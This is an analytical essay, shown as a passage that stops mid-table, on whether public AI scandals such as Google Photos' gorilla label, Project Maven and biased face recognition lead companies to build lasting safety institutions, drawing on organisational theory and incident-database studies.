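# Do Embarrassing AI Incidents Produce Lasting Safety Institutions?

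## The claim and how to test it

An AI incident is a publicly reported event in which an AI system, or a company's use of one, caused or nearly caused harm, or caused serious embarrassment. In a well-known early case in 2015, Google's photo app labelled two Black people as gorillas. Companies usually respond to such events with an apology and a quick fix. Sometimes they also set up something meant to last, such as a list of principles, an ethics team or a committee that reviews products before launch. People who follow the industry often say that scandals drive companies to do this.

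The strong form of the claim is that incidents cause lasting safety institutions, meaning bodies, rules or duties that still constrain a company years after the news coverage has ended. The weak form is that incidents cause some response, which hardly anyone disputes, since a single apology is enough to make it true. Sceptics think scandals produce only documents, while daily work carries on much as before. The difference matters most when safety measures become a commercial disadvantage, as they did in the competition that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. If the strong form is right, companies entered that competition with working safeguards that earlier incidents had produced, whereas if the sceptics are right, they had only published documents.

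### What companies set up

The table puts the usual responses in order of how much they constrain a company, weakest at the top.

| Response | What it is | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | An apology or a promise to do better | Nothing |
| Principles document | A published statement of what the company will or will not do with AI | Nothing by itself, though employees and reporters can quote it against the company |
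| Advisory board | A group of outsiders who advise the company | Nothing, unless its charter lets it bind the company |
| Specialist team | Employees whose main job is ethics, responsibility or safety work | Whatever it can persuade other teams to drop |
| Review office | A standing internal body that examines products or uses | Particular designs and uses, by requiring changes |
| Release gate | A check that a model or product must pass before launch, with a named person or body able to say no | The launch |
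| Legal duty | An obligation set by statute, regulator, court or settlement | Whatever conduct it covers, and the company cannot drop it by itself |

The order follows formal power, but real cases don't fit it neatly. An advisory board with a binding charter ranks above a specialist team that nobody consults. Safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, could rank almost anywhere. A framework works as a release gate if a named executive must refuse a launch when the safeguards are missing, but it amounts to a principles document if nobody has to check compliance. Everything short of a legal duty depends on the continued support of the company's leaders.

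### Why a response might last, or only seem to

The best-known theory of what follows a public alarm is the "issue-attention cycle" in American public life, which Anthony Downs described in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). At first, a problem worries only experts and interest groups. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, and people feel confident that somebody can solve the problem soon. They gradually learn what a solution would cost, and that the problem is partly caused by things many of them benefit from, as smog is by cars. They get discouraged or bored, and a newer problem draws their attention. Interest in the old one stays low for a long time, with occasional revivals.

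Downs wrote that the bodies and programmes governments create while public interest is high "almost always persist", and that they often have some effect after the public has lost interest. On this view, a scandal holds public attention only briefly, and its lasting effect depends on whether anyone creates an institution in that time.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested the idea on 2,071 creations, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In defence, welfare and three other areas, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it, which supports Downs. But governments more often replaced the new bodies than left them as they were founded. In commerce, for example, replacements rose from 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 percent in the 1940s.

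Downs's optimism may apply only weakly to companies. A federal agency often has a founding law, its own budget and organised clients who will defend it. A company's ethics team has a manager and an annual budget, and the chief executive can usually dissolve it without consulting anyone outside the company. Downs's optimism fits legal duties much better than teams or boards.

The sceptics can draw on the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), who argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations adopt many of their offices and procedures because laws, professions and public opinion expect them, whether or not these improve the work. An organisation with the expected structure looks legitimate, which brings it money and protection from blame. In one of their examples, companies need safety departments and No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the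 signs.

Following such expectations often gets in the way of efficient work. Meyer and Rowan thought organisations escape this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while daily work goes on without it. To keep the two separate, managers leave goals vague, delegate to professionals and inspect as little as possible, because a serious inspection would document the gap.

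A decoupled structure can last a long time because it earns the company goodwill and interferes with very little. Counting surviving ethics offices is therefore a poor way to settle the question. Downs would expect them to survive, and so would Meyer and Rowan, for quite different reasons. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling does harm overall, and they thought that people who publicly commit themselves to a structure may also work behind the scenes to make things turn out well.

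Research on how organisations learn from failure is more hopeful. Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit and found that they learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot those lessons more slowly. If AI companies learn in the same way, a bad enough incident should lead to lasting improvements in practice, whether or not they set up a committee.

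The statistics behind such findings are shakier than they look. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, a later critique of the method, examines the standard regression, which predicts whether an attempt fails from the running totals of earlier successes and failures:

Failure = α + β₁ × (successes so far) + β₂ × (failures so far) + error

Researchers take a negative β₂ as a sign of learning because it implies that organisations with more past failures have fewer future ones. In the critique's 1,000 simulated histories, attempts failed purely at random, so no learning was possible, yet the regression still produced statistically significant "learning" in most of them. This happens partly because every attempt between two failures is by definition a success, so the count of successes rises until the next failure. That pattern forces β₁ to be positive, and β₂ comes out negative, whether or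 not the organisation has learned anything.

A corrected test on more than 111,000 American liver transplants found no direct evidence of learning. If anything, when a patient died within a day of surgery, the next patient at the same centre was somewhat more likely to die that quickly. This does not refute Madsen and Desai, since such studies differ in their details, but it means that learning is not a safe default assumption.

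The rocket comparison may also mislead because a failed launch directly hurts the organisation responsible, destroying something it was trying to deliver. When an AI product insults or injures somebody, much of the harm falls on that person. The company may suffer mostly bad publicity, which it can reduce without learning much.

### Four tests of durability

Since mere survival is weak evidence, each structure faces four questions.

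1. Does it still exist? Peters and Hogwood distinguish termination, where a government abolishes a body and puts nothing in its place, from succession, where a new body takes over similar problems. The same distinction works for companies. A renamed or merged team has survived if its successor does the same job, and a company's announcement of a "reorganisation" does not settle whether it does.
2. Does it still have authority? An office that could once require changes may now only recommend them.
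3. Does it still have staff and money?
4. Has anyone since used it against the company's commercial interest, for instance to delay a launch or turn down a sale?

The question about commercial interest matters most, because a decoupled structure can pass the others, at least on paper. It is also the hardest to answer from outside. A review office that rejects bad ideas early leaves little for the public to see, so a lack of known refusals is a reason for doubt, but not proof. A single refusal doesn't prove much either if the product was going to lose money anyway.

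### Did the incident cause it?

A structure could pass all four tests even if the incident before it played no part in its creation. Timing is the easiest evidence to get and the weakest. When Peters and Hogwood compared federal reorganisations with opinion polls, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas, a decade later in four, and earlier in one, social welfare. Anyone who knew only the order of events in a single case could easily misjudge whether the reorganisation was a response to public concern or the reverse.

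Stated reasons are better evidence, though a company may present an old plan as a response to criticism, or a forced response as an old plan. Internal documents, when a lawsuit or leak reveals them, are better still because they can show whether a proposal was already under discussion and what led the company to adopt it. The remaining check is to compare the company with others that had no incident. If they set up the same office at about the same time, something other than the incident was probably the cause. Meyer and Rowan give a reason to expect this, since they argue that organisations in general adopt safety programmes once laws, unions and public opinion treat them as normal.

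The main rival causes are these:

- Regulation that a company expects, and hopes to soften or get ahead of.
- Protest by its own employees.
- Demands from customers, who may want assurances before they buy.
- The convictions of its leaders, who may have wanted the structure all along.

In practice, these other causes are hard to separate from incidents. A scandal may provoke the employee protest that leads to a new structure, which makes the scandal an indirect cause. Or it may only bring forward by a few months a structure that was coming anyway. The useful test is whether the structure would exist in roughly its present form if the incident had never happened.

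The public record is also skewed in two ways, which bias conclusions in different directions. First, reporters cover the end of an ethics team but not a review office's usual meeting, so safety structures look more fragile than they are. Second, famous scandals are unrepresentative of incidents in general. They tend to involve well-known companies and vivid harms, and a company under that much scrutiny has unusual reasons to announce something. Conclusions drawn from these scandals probably exaggerate the effect of an ordinary incident, and incident databases only partly solve this problem.

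### Google Photos and the gorilla label

Google released its Photos app in May 2015. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and stopped applying the label. According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), an executive also promised longer-term work, including "better recognition of dark-skinned faces".

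More than two years later, WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported a test of the app on 40,000 images. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it was blocking those words and had blocked "gorilla" since the 2015 incident. Some of its other public systems could still identify gorillas.

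In May 2023, reporters tried again with 44 images for The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023). The app still found no gorillas, and it no longer found baboons or orangutans, which WIRED had been able to find in 2018. Lemurs were the only primates it found among those the reporters tried.

That appears to be the latest systematic check of the gorilla block. Google still uses the method. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reported in August that the app blocked searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana", while "hemp" brought up the same sort of picture.

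The fix lasted at least nearly eight years, and the incident plainly caused it, since Google itself gave the incident as the origin. But a blocked word is not an institution, because it has no staff and no authority over any other product. It probably survived because it needs almost no upkeep. Google also didn't have to act against its own interest. A spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, guessed that Google could by then tell primates from people but feared the damage to its reputation if it made the mistake again.

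Apple complicates the comparison because its photo app also failed to find most primates in the 2023 test, though the newspaper mentioned no such scandal at Apple. *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device*, a 2019 post on Apple's support forum, had already described a phone that showed monkeys under "animals" but nothing under "monkey", which suggests the app recognised monkeys but blocked the word. Apple declined to comment. If it was copying Google, one company's incident changed the behaviour of both, and using Apple as the company without an incident would hide that effect.

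It is much less clear whether any institution came with the block. The obvious candidate is Google's Ethical AI group, a specialist team that Margaret Mitchell co-founded. She joined Google after the incident, worked with the Photos team and supported removing the label "at least for a while". That is evidence of timing and involvement, but it does not show that Google formed the group because of Alciné's photographs.

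The wider problem continued after the apology. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 case in which software labelled a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer as a "gun". Asked about later failures, a Google spokesperson pointed to the company's AI Principles, as sceptics would expect.

The best sign of learning is a smaller episode years after the Photos error, when Google's internal testing found that its Nest home-security camera was mistaking some Black people for animals. Google fixed the fault before users had access to the product. Two former employees said that too few people had tried the Photos feature before it launched in 2015. If the later testing was a standing requirement, it may be the closest thing to an institution that the incident produced. However, the Nest account comes from one unnamed person who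 worked at Google at the time, and it is unclear from that account whether anyone could have stopped the camera's launch.

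## What systematic studies show about companies' responses

The gorilla label is a single case, and other cases ended differently. Counting what companies did after hundreds of incidents is a fairer test. Three recent studies did roughly this, using public databases of news reports about AI failures. Their counts are relevant to whether scandals create lasting institutions, although the researchers were not asking that question.

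In *What Comes After Harm?*, Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied all 1,060 complete entries submitted before December 2024 to the volunteer-maintained AIAAIC repository. They read 200 incidents closely to define ten kinds of response, then used a language model to label which responses each entry described and who was behind them. The model's labels matched those of human coders for 87 percent of responses and 79 percent of actors, so small differences between the counts mean little.

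*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the 962 incidents and 4,743 news reports in the AI Incident Database, which was inspired by aviation's accident records. The paper sorts every incident by who built the system, who ran it and whom it harmed, and looks closely at the 48 incidents that the database's editors had tagged as having a response.

The largest of the three studies, *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026), combined both of those databases with a bigger one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, for a total of 9,705 records. A language model found no response to an AI incident in 2,803 of them, and a formatting error removed nine more. The model gave each of the remaining 6,893 records up to five labels from a list of 32.

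The three studies are not independent, because the largest shares a database with each of the others. It also counts some incidents more than once, such as a dispute over bad advice from Air Canada's chatbot, which has a record in all three of its databases. All three studies depend on what reporters wrote and what contributors chose to submit. One prolific contributor told Richards and colleagues that they stopped adding reports on an incident when the articles became repetitive or when they ran out of time.

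### Mostly statements

AI companies most often responded with public statements, which they made in 489 of the 1,060 incidents that Xiao and colleagues coded. They changed a design in 109, discontinued something in 39 and were involved in a change of law or policy in 29. The table gives the share of all incidents in which companies and governments took each kind of action.

| Response | AI companies | Regulators and governments |
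|---|---|---|
| Public statement | 46.1% | 0.3% |
| Design change | 10.3% | 0.8% |
| Content removal or product recall | 9.2% | 1.9% |
| Investigation | 6.8% | 20.8% |
| Compensation | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| Discontinued product or feature | 3.7% | 0.6% |
| Change of law or policy | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Penalty, such as a fine or dismissal | 1.1% | 9.5% |

A company's defense of itself counts as a statement, just as an apology does. When Tesla faced a lawsuit over a crash involving its driving software, it released vehicle logs to suggest that the driver was at fault. Moodbeam, a startup that critics accused of emotional surveillance at work, defended its product as a way to support remote staff.

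Richards and colleagues looked for a stricter kind of response, a public and official acknowledgement by whoever built or ran the system. The editors had tagged 163 reports across 48 incidents as responses, but 97 percent of those reports did not meet the database's own definition, so the 48 incidents should not be counted as 48 official responses. Many of the reports described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist, often to blame somebody else.

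Only five reports contained an official response that a company had volunteered. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that posted racist messages, and an incident report on a security robot that collided with a toddler. Google also put out a statement after its Gemini chatbot generated pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The companies said they meant to learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently.

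The total number of official responses is surely higher than five, because the editors started tagging only in 2023 and a company's blog post enters the database only if someone submits it. Still, the content of these five is discouraging, because they are cases where a company chose to explain itself.

Popchanovska and colleagues found more activity, partly because they excluded records that described no response. Their most common label was "Incident Investigation", which appeared on 30 to 43 percent of records depending on the database, followed by "Incident Reporting". An investigation is sometimes a more serious response than a statement, but it is temporary, and outsiders may never learn what it found. In one of Xiao's cases, the chief executive of the design company Figma opened an internal review of an AI feature suspected of copying other people's designs, but the company never fully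 disclosed the findings.

### How few responses build anything

In Xiao's study, 28 percent of incidents led to some "Reform", the category closest to institution-building, which means structural change intended to prevent future harm. This figure depends on whether product removals count as Reform, and the paper classifies them inconsistently. Its table of categories lists them under Reform, but its text discusses them under "Remedy", the category for punishment and compensation.

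The 28 percent figure for Reform must include removals. Without them, Reform consists of design changes (112 incidents, whoever made them), changes of law or policy (79) and discontinued products (47). Even if no incident involved two of these, they total only 238, or 22 percent of the 1,060 incidents. Confusingly, the paper's discussion section gives 22 percent for structural actions but lists product recalls among them.

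Neither figure is much use for judging whether incidents produce lasting institutions. Microsoft's decision to shut down Tay counts as Reform, as does the decision by FaceApp, a photo-editing app, to drop a "hot" filter that critics had called racist. Google's block on the word "gorilla" would presumably qualify as well. These are real changes, and some may last, but they create no body or rule that could stop another bad product.

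The 29 incidents in which companies helped to change a law or policy are more relevant, but the changes vary in significance. After a defamatory video, the AI video company Synthesia limited content creation to verified business customers and banned topics such as politics and race. These restrictions have some force and probably cost the company some sales. The same category includes TikTok's addition of a Dutch version of its privacy policy after users complained. The study has no separate category for a new team or review board, so a company that created one might appear under policy change or not at all.

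Popchanovska and colleagues have a label for "Board Structure & Oversight", but it seems to be rare. To check the model's work, they drew a sample of 300 records, weighted to include uncommon labels. The model had applied the board label to 13 of them, while the most common labels reached 50. The full collection of 6,893 records therefore has at least 13 with the board label, but the weighted sample can't show how common the label is overall. Protections against conflicts of interest were rarer still. That label appeared on six records in the sample, which must be all there were in the collection, because the sample included every record with a label that appeared fewer than ten times.

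The study's totals also give a rough upper limit on the share of labels that describe governance measures. About 15 percent of all labels remain after subtracting those for operations, transparency, restrictions, legal action, money and denial, and that remainder includes every technical safeguard as well as every kind of governance measure, from boards to whistleblower protection. The true share is probably higher than the labels suggest, because companies have less reason to publicise a new committee than a product fix, and reporters have less reason to cover one. But the popular claim is that public embarrassment produces visible reform, and very little appears in these data.

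Even the visible part may be overstated, because the researchers did not check whether anyone carried out the actions the articles described. They gave announced plans the same labels as completed ones. One of their cases was CNET, a technology news site that eventually corrected more than half of the stories it had written with AI. CNET told its staff in January 2023 that it would stop using AI to generate articles, but by February it was reportedly preparing to start again.

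That case was one of five types of incident that the researchers traced from initial failure to longer-term changes. The others were fake legal citations, chatbots that harmed vulnerable users, false accusations against real people, and bad information given to the public. The nearest thing to a new institution was a "trusted tester" programme that Google announced for its chatbot Bard after an error in a promotional video. For chatbots that harmed vulnerable users, by far the most serious of the five types, the records contained announcements of longer-term changes but no evidence that any had been completed.

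### When the response goes further

Richards and colleagues found no sign that responses are better when everyone knows which company is to blame. Incidents in which one organisation had both built and run the system made up about 45 percent of the total, but only 33 percent of those with a tagged response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or run the system were 9.4 percent of the total and 29 percent of those with a response.

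Most of the incidents with unknown culprits involved deepfakes, and people other than the culprits responded. At a high school in New Jersey, students circulated fake nude images of female classmates. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to educate students about misuse, the police investigated and there were calls for new laws. The researchers suspect that people mobilised partly because they had no company to complain to. If so, a scandal can produce a strong social response without changing any AI company.

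Where a company did respond, three circumstances seemed to go with a fuller response:

- An existing law applied. In seven incidents with responses, a company had harmed users of a system that it both built and ran. Authorities held the company to account in three of them, in some cases under existing trade or data law. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, such as an acknowledgement or a temporarily disabled feature.
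- The victim was an organisation. Microsoft launched an official inquiry within a month of one such incident. After Tay, which harmed ordinary users, it shut down the chatbot and published a blog post.
- The police or another public body was using the system, and a court or independent researchers could examine it. Police in Detroit described new safeguards on face recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

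These findings rest on a handful of incidents, and the researchers call the evidence about organisational victims tentative. The finding that law matters is the most credible, because the larger counts support it. In Xiao's data, governments were involved in changes of law or policy in 54 incidents, compared with 29 for AI companies, and were behind almost all the penalties.

It is harder to tell how often incidents lead to legal or regulatory action. Popchanovska and colleagues found legal, regulatory or enforcement action in 33.5 to 44.6 percent of records, depending on the database. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, found only a few legal actions. Xiao and colleagues found lawsuits or other formal complaints in 16.6 percent of incidents.

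Much of the gap probably arises because the studies counted different things. Popchanovska's category includes government investigations, which Xiao's team recorded separately, and her percentages leave out records with no response. News outlets are also more likely to report lawsuits than quiet engineering work. Legal action does not necessarily create a legal duty, since a lawsuit counts once it is filed, and few of the suits in Xiao's data had been resolved.

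The low rate of denial, 3.3 to 4.4 percent of records, does not show that companies usually admit fault. Popchanovska and colleagues think the figure is too low. They meant the label to cover silence and delay as well as open denial, but companies that stay silent seldom get articles written about them. Companies also avoid blame in milder ways. When reporters accused *Sports Illustrated* of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, its publisher pointed to an outside supplier. The developer of a hospital algorithm that predicted sepsis poorly said that its customers could adjust the model themselves.

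### Named and unnamed companies

Incident databases leave out companies that had no incident, so they cannot show that an incident caused whatever followed it. Two older studies come closer to showing cause. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe and publicly named the three suppliers, Microsoft, IBM and Face++. All three companies' software misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men, but about 21 to 35 percent of darker-skinned women.

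*Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies that the first audit had not named. The table shows the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first audit | First audit | Repeat audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
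| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies that had been embarrassed improved a great deal, while the other two, Amazon and Kairos, performed roughly as the first three had in the first audit. This is about the best evidence available that public embarrassment changes a product, though it isn't conclusive. The first audit did not include Amazon and Kairos, so they might have been improving as well. The repeat audit also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its software to them.

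But a company can lower its product's error rate without giving anyone the power to block a launch. Better accuracy also makes the product easier to sell, so the improvement is weak evidence of what a company would do when safety costs it money. Whether to sell face recognition to the police at all was a separate decision. The audits measured particular versions of software from 2017 and 2018, and they don't show whether any of the five companies went on testing for this kind of bias.

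### Companies without a scandal

The same comparison would be very useful for committees and policies.

The best available figures come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which examined 1,000 companies in 13 sectors. Fowler's *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice* reports that 48 percent disclosed an AI strategy or guidelines. Of those, 71 percent included principles such as ethical or trustworthy AI, and 76 percent reported oversight by management, or about 34 and 36 percent of the whole sample.

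It is very unlikely that a third of these companies had a notorious AI failure. The sample includes energy and materials firms, while famous incidents cluster around a few technology companies. Sixteen of the largest built or ran the system in 35 percent of Richards's incidents. So many companies seem to adopt some AI governance without a scandal of their own. Firms in Europe, the Middle East and Africa are generally ahead, and Fowler thinks the likely reason is regulation, since the European Union's AI Act was approaching. In the Americas, only 38 percent of companies had published an AI policy.

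Investors may matter too. The share of companies in the S&P 500 index that disclosed a material AI risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. Incidents could still contribute indirectly, because one company's disaster can frighten its competitors, its investors and lawmakers. The survey can't separate these influences because it does not divide companies by whether they had an incident.

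The findings do give the sceptics some support. Only 41 percent of the companies with an AI strategy, or about a fifth of the whole sample, made their AI policies available to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. A policy that employees can't read is hard to explain except as a display for outsiders, which is what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling.

None of these studies followed a new structure over time to see whether it survived. Incident databases record what news reports said a company did or promised, and the Thomson Reuters Foundation's figures cover what companies have disclosed, whether or not an incident prompted it. Raji and Buolamwini did a follow-up, but they measured software. A direct test would start with a set like the 29 incidents in which Xiao's team found companies changing a law or policy. Researchers would return to each company several years later and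 ask the four questions about durability of whatever it had set up.

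## Principles documents and promises not to build or sell

Principles documents suit that kind of follow-up because the texts are public and many date from 2018 or earlier. Google's is the most useful because it came out soon after a scandal and listed things the company would not build, and the US military has since wanted to buy work close to what the list ruled out.

### The first wave

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines, 88 percent of them released after 2016. Private companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. Many of the documents listed the same principles: transparency appeared in 73, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. They differed far more on what these words meant and how to put them into practice.

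The companies that wrote these documents included Google, Microsoft, Sony, SAP, Deutsche Telekom, Telefónica and Unity, which makes software for video games. Few of them were known for an AI scandal. A company that published general principles in 2018 was doing the same as many others, so a scandal can explain at most the timing and the more specific promises.

The best-known criticism is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He argued that doctors also work from broad principles, but medicine has things that AI development lacks: a shared aim (the patient's health), a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into daily practice, and penalties. A negligent doctor can lose their licence to practise, whereas a software engineer usually doesn't need one. Mittelstadt cited a review of earlier research which found that codes of ethics had no discernible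 effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

He also thought that concern about reputation restrains a company only while the public remembers the problem, much as Downs would predict. Meanwhile, a published promise gives lawmakers a reason not to regulate.

Mittelstadt thought that scandals can lead to lasting principles. The Nuremberg Code on human experiments followed Nazi atrocities, and the American rules on research ethics followed the abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study. He argued that principles in medicine have lasted because courts, licensing boards and ethics committees enforce them.

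### Project Maven and Google's AI Principles

In September 2017, Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a US military programme that used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage. Few people at Google knew about the work until March 2018, when reporters revealed it and employees began to protest. More than 3,000 signed a petition, Fortune (2018) reported, and about a dozen resigned. The petition called on the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and to draft, "publicize, and enforce a clear policy" that Google would never build warfare technology.

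Google told its staff that the contract was worth only $9 million. Leaks later showed that senior executives thought it could grow to $250 million a year and lead to other defence work, according to The Intercept (2019).

Fortune (2018) reported that in April Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told employees the company was drafting ethical principles and would take on no more work like Maven without them. On June 1 she announced that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune, *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). Pichai published the AI Principles six days later.

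Google may have started drafting its Principles before the protest that appears to have prompted them. *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, a Google staff biography, dates the work to 2017, when Gennai wrote the Principles with a group of experts from several fields. Google was probably already writing general principles like those other companies were publishing, and the protest probably made it finish them and add or sharpen the list of refusals. Only the drafts could show when each part was written.

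Most of *AI at Google* (2018), Pichai's post announcing the Principles, covers seven objectives that resemble everybody else's, such as being socially beneficial and avoiding unfair bias. The unusual part is a list of AI that Google would not "design or deploy":

- Technology likely to cause overall harm. If there was a material risk of harm, Google would go ahead only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.
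- Weapons, and other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly facilitate injury.
- Surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms".
- Technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Pichai added that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment and search and rescue.

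The petition had asked for much more. The weapons exclusion may not even have covered Maven, since Google could have argued that the main purpose of labelling objects in video is analysis. The exclusion for overall harm ruled out little, because it left Google to weigh the benefits against the risks.

Google's own employees interpret the Principles. Google says that reviewers follow earlier decisions as precedents and that a council of senior executives decides questions that might affect several products. Outsiders have no vote. Google set up an outside council to advise on such questions in 2019, but it lasted little more than a week. Google can also change the text whenever it likes, and Pichai's post mentioned "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

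### What the exclusions did while they lasted

In October 2018, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract. Fortune (2018) reported that Google was unsure the work would fit the Principles, and that it also disliked the Pentagon's plan to give the whole contract to one supplier. The case is some evidence that the Principles led Google to give up business, but it is weaker evidence than the size of the contract suggests. Google gave up only a chance of winning, and its objection to a single supplier may mean that it didn't expect to win.

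A less famous refusal from the same year may be more convincing. Google decided not to release general-purpose face-recognition tools for other developers to build on, "despite potential business opportunities", as it wrote in its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021). Competitors were already selling such tools.

Reviewers could also use the Principles to approve work. In March 2019, a Google executive told staff that another technology company would take over Google's work on Maven and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. The Intercept reported that Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier. This was consistent with the Principles, which said Google would consider whether it was building something specially for a customer or providing a general-purpose tool. Google could therefore leave Maven and still supply computing power for it.

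Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the terms bar both companies from shutting the services down or denying them to particular government bodies. Google has said that the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. But a supplier's most effective response to a forbidden use is to cut off the customer, and Google gave up that option while its exclusions were still in force.

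### The revision of February 2025

On February 4, 2025, Google published a new version of the Principles that no longer included the list of excluded uses. The new version was built around three "core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress.

| Excluded in 2018 | Position after February 2025 |
|---|---|
| AI likely to cause overall harm, subject to a weighing of benefits and risks | Google weighs whether the benefits substantially outweigh the potential risks |
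| Weapons | No exclusion |
| Surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms | No exclusion |
| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Google says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

The weighing of benefits against risks, which had been the weakest of the exclusions, became the general rule.

James Manyika, a Google executive, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the company's reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies now had their own frameworks. They also cited a global competition for AI leadership. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things,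 "supports national security".

They did not mention that the exclusions were gone. When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to a blog post that did not mention the old promises either, Fortune (2025) reported.

The argument about general-purpose technology has some force, because it is hard to name the principal purpose of a model that writes emails, analyses satellite pictures and plans logistics. But Google could have rewritten its ban on weapons to address this instead of removing it. The company could still have refused to build a targeting system, whatever else its models were used for. The appeal to competition and national security explains the deletion better. Politics may have mattered too, since the change came weeks after Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration.

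The exclusions lasted six years and eight months, including the first two years of competition after ChatGPT's release. A strict sceptic would probably have expected them to end sooner.

### Google's military work since then

Google withdrew from at least one weapons project after dropping the ban. In February 2026 it quit a $100 million contest to develop drone swarms, following an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. The public learned of this only in April. So even without a written exclusion, reviewers could still turn work down, or at least supply the reasons for doing so.

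News of the drone contest came out on the same day as news of a much larger commitment. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reported that Google signed an agreement on April 27 that lets the Pentagon use its AI for classified work. The agreement covers "any lawful government purpose". More than 580 employees had just signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse.

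*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under Google's agreement with the Pentagon, the technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, read the contract as also requiring Google to remove any safeguards that block something lawful the government wants to do. He thought the terms were looser than OpenAI's, though OpenAI had published less of its contract.

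The old exclusions probably would not have stopped this deal by themselves. Google was selling access to a general-purpose model, and it could have said that injuring people was not the model's principal purpose. But Google had also promised not to deploy AI for certain kinds of surveillance, and it could hardly keep that promise on a classified network where it had no veto over how its customer used the product. Because it had dropped the exclusions, Google did not have to explain this conflict.

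Google (2026) wrote in its February report on responsible AI that the Principles continue to guide its work. They therefore pass the test of existence, but they no longer restrict work on weapons and surveillance.

Several employees have left over the military work. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned after spending two months trying to prevent the deal, as he recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the company's military contracts, according to Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026). EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that Google has not withdrawn from the agreement and is one of eight companies that the Pentagon named on May 1 as having agreements for AI on classified networks.

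### Face recognition and the police

In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft made a narrower kind of promise when they restricted their sales of face recognition within four days of one another. A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd on May 25, and large protests against police racism had followed.

| Company | Promise | Exceptions and gaps | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, June 8 | To stop offering "general purpose" face recognition and analysis software, with no end date | Systems built for a particular customer | Agreed to supply a system that matches faces and fingerprints to the British government, as reported in 2023 |
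| Amazon, June 10 | No police use of its face recognition for one year | Organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims could continue | Extended until further notice in May 2021; still in force in January 2024, according to Amazon |
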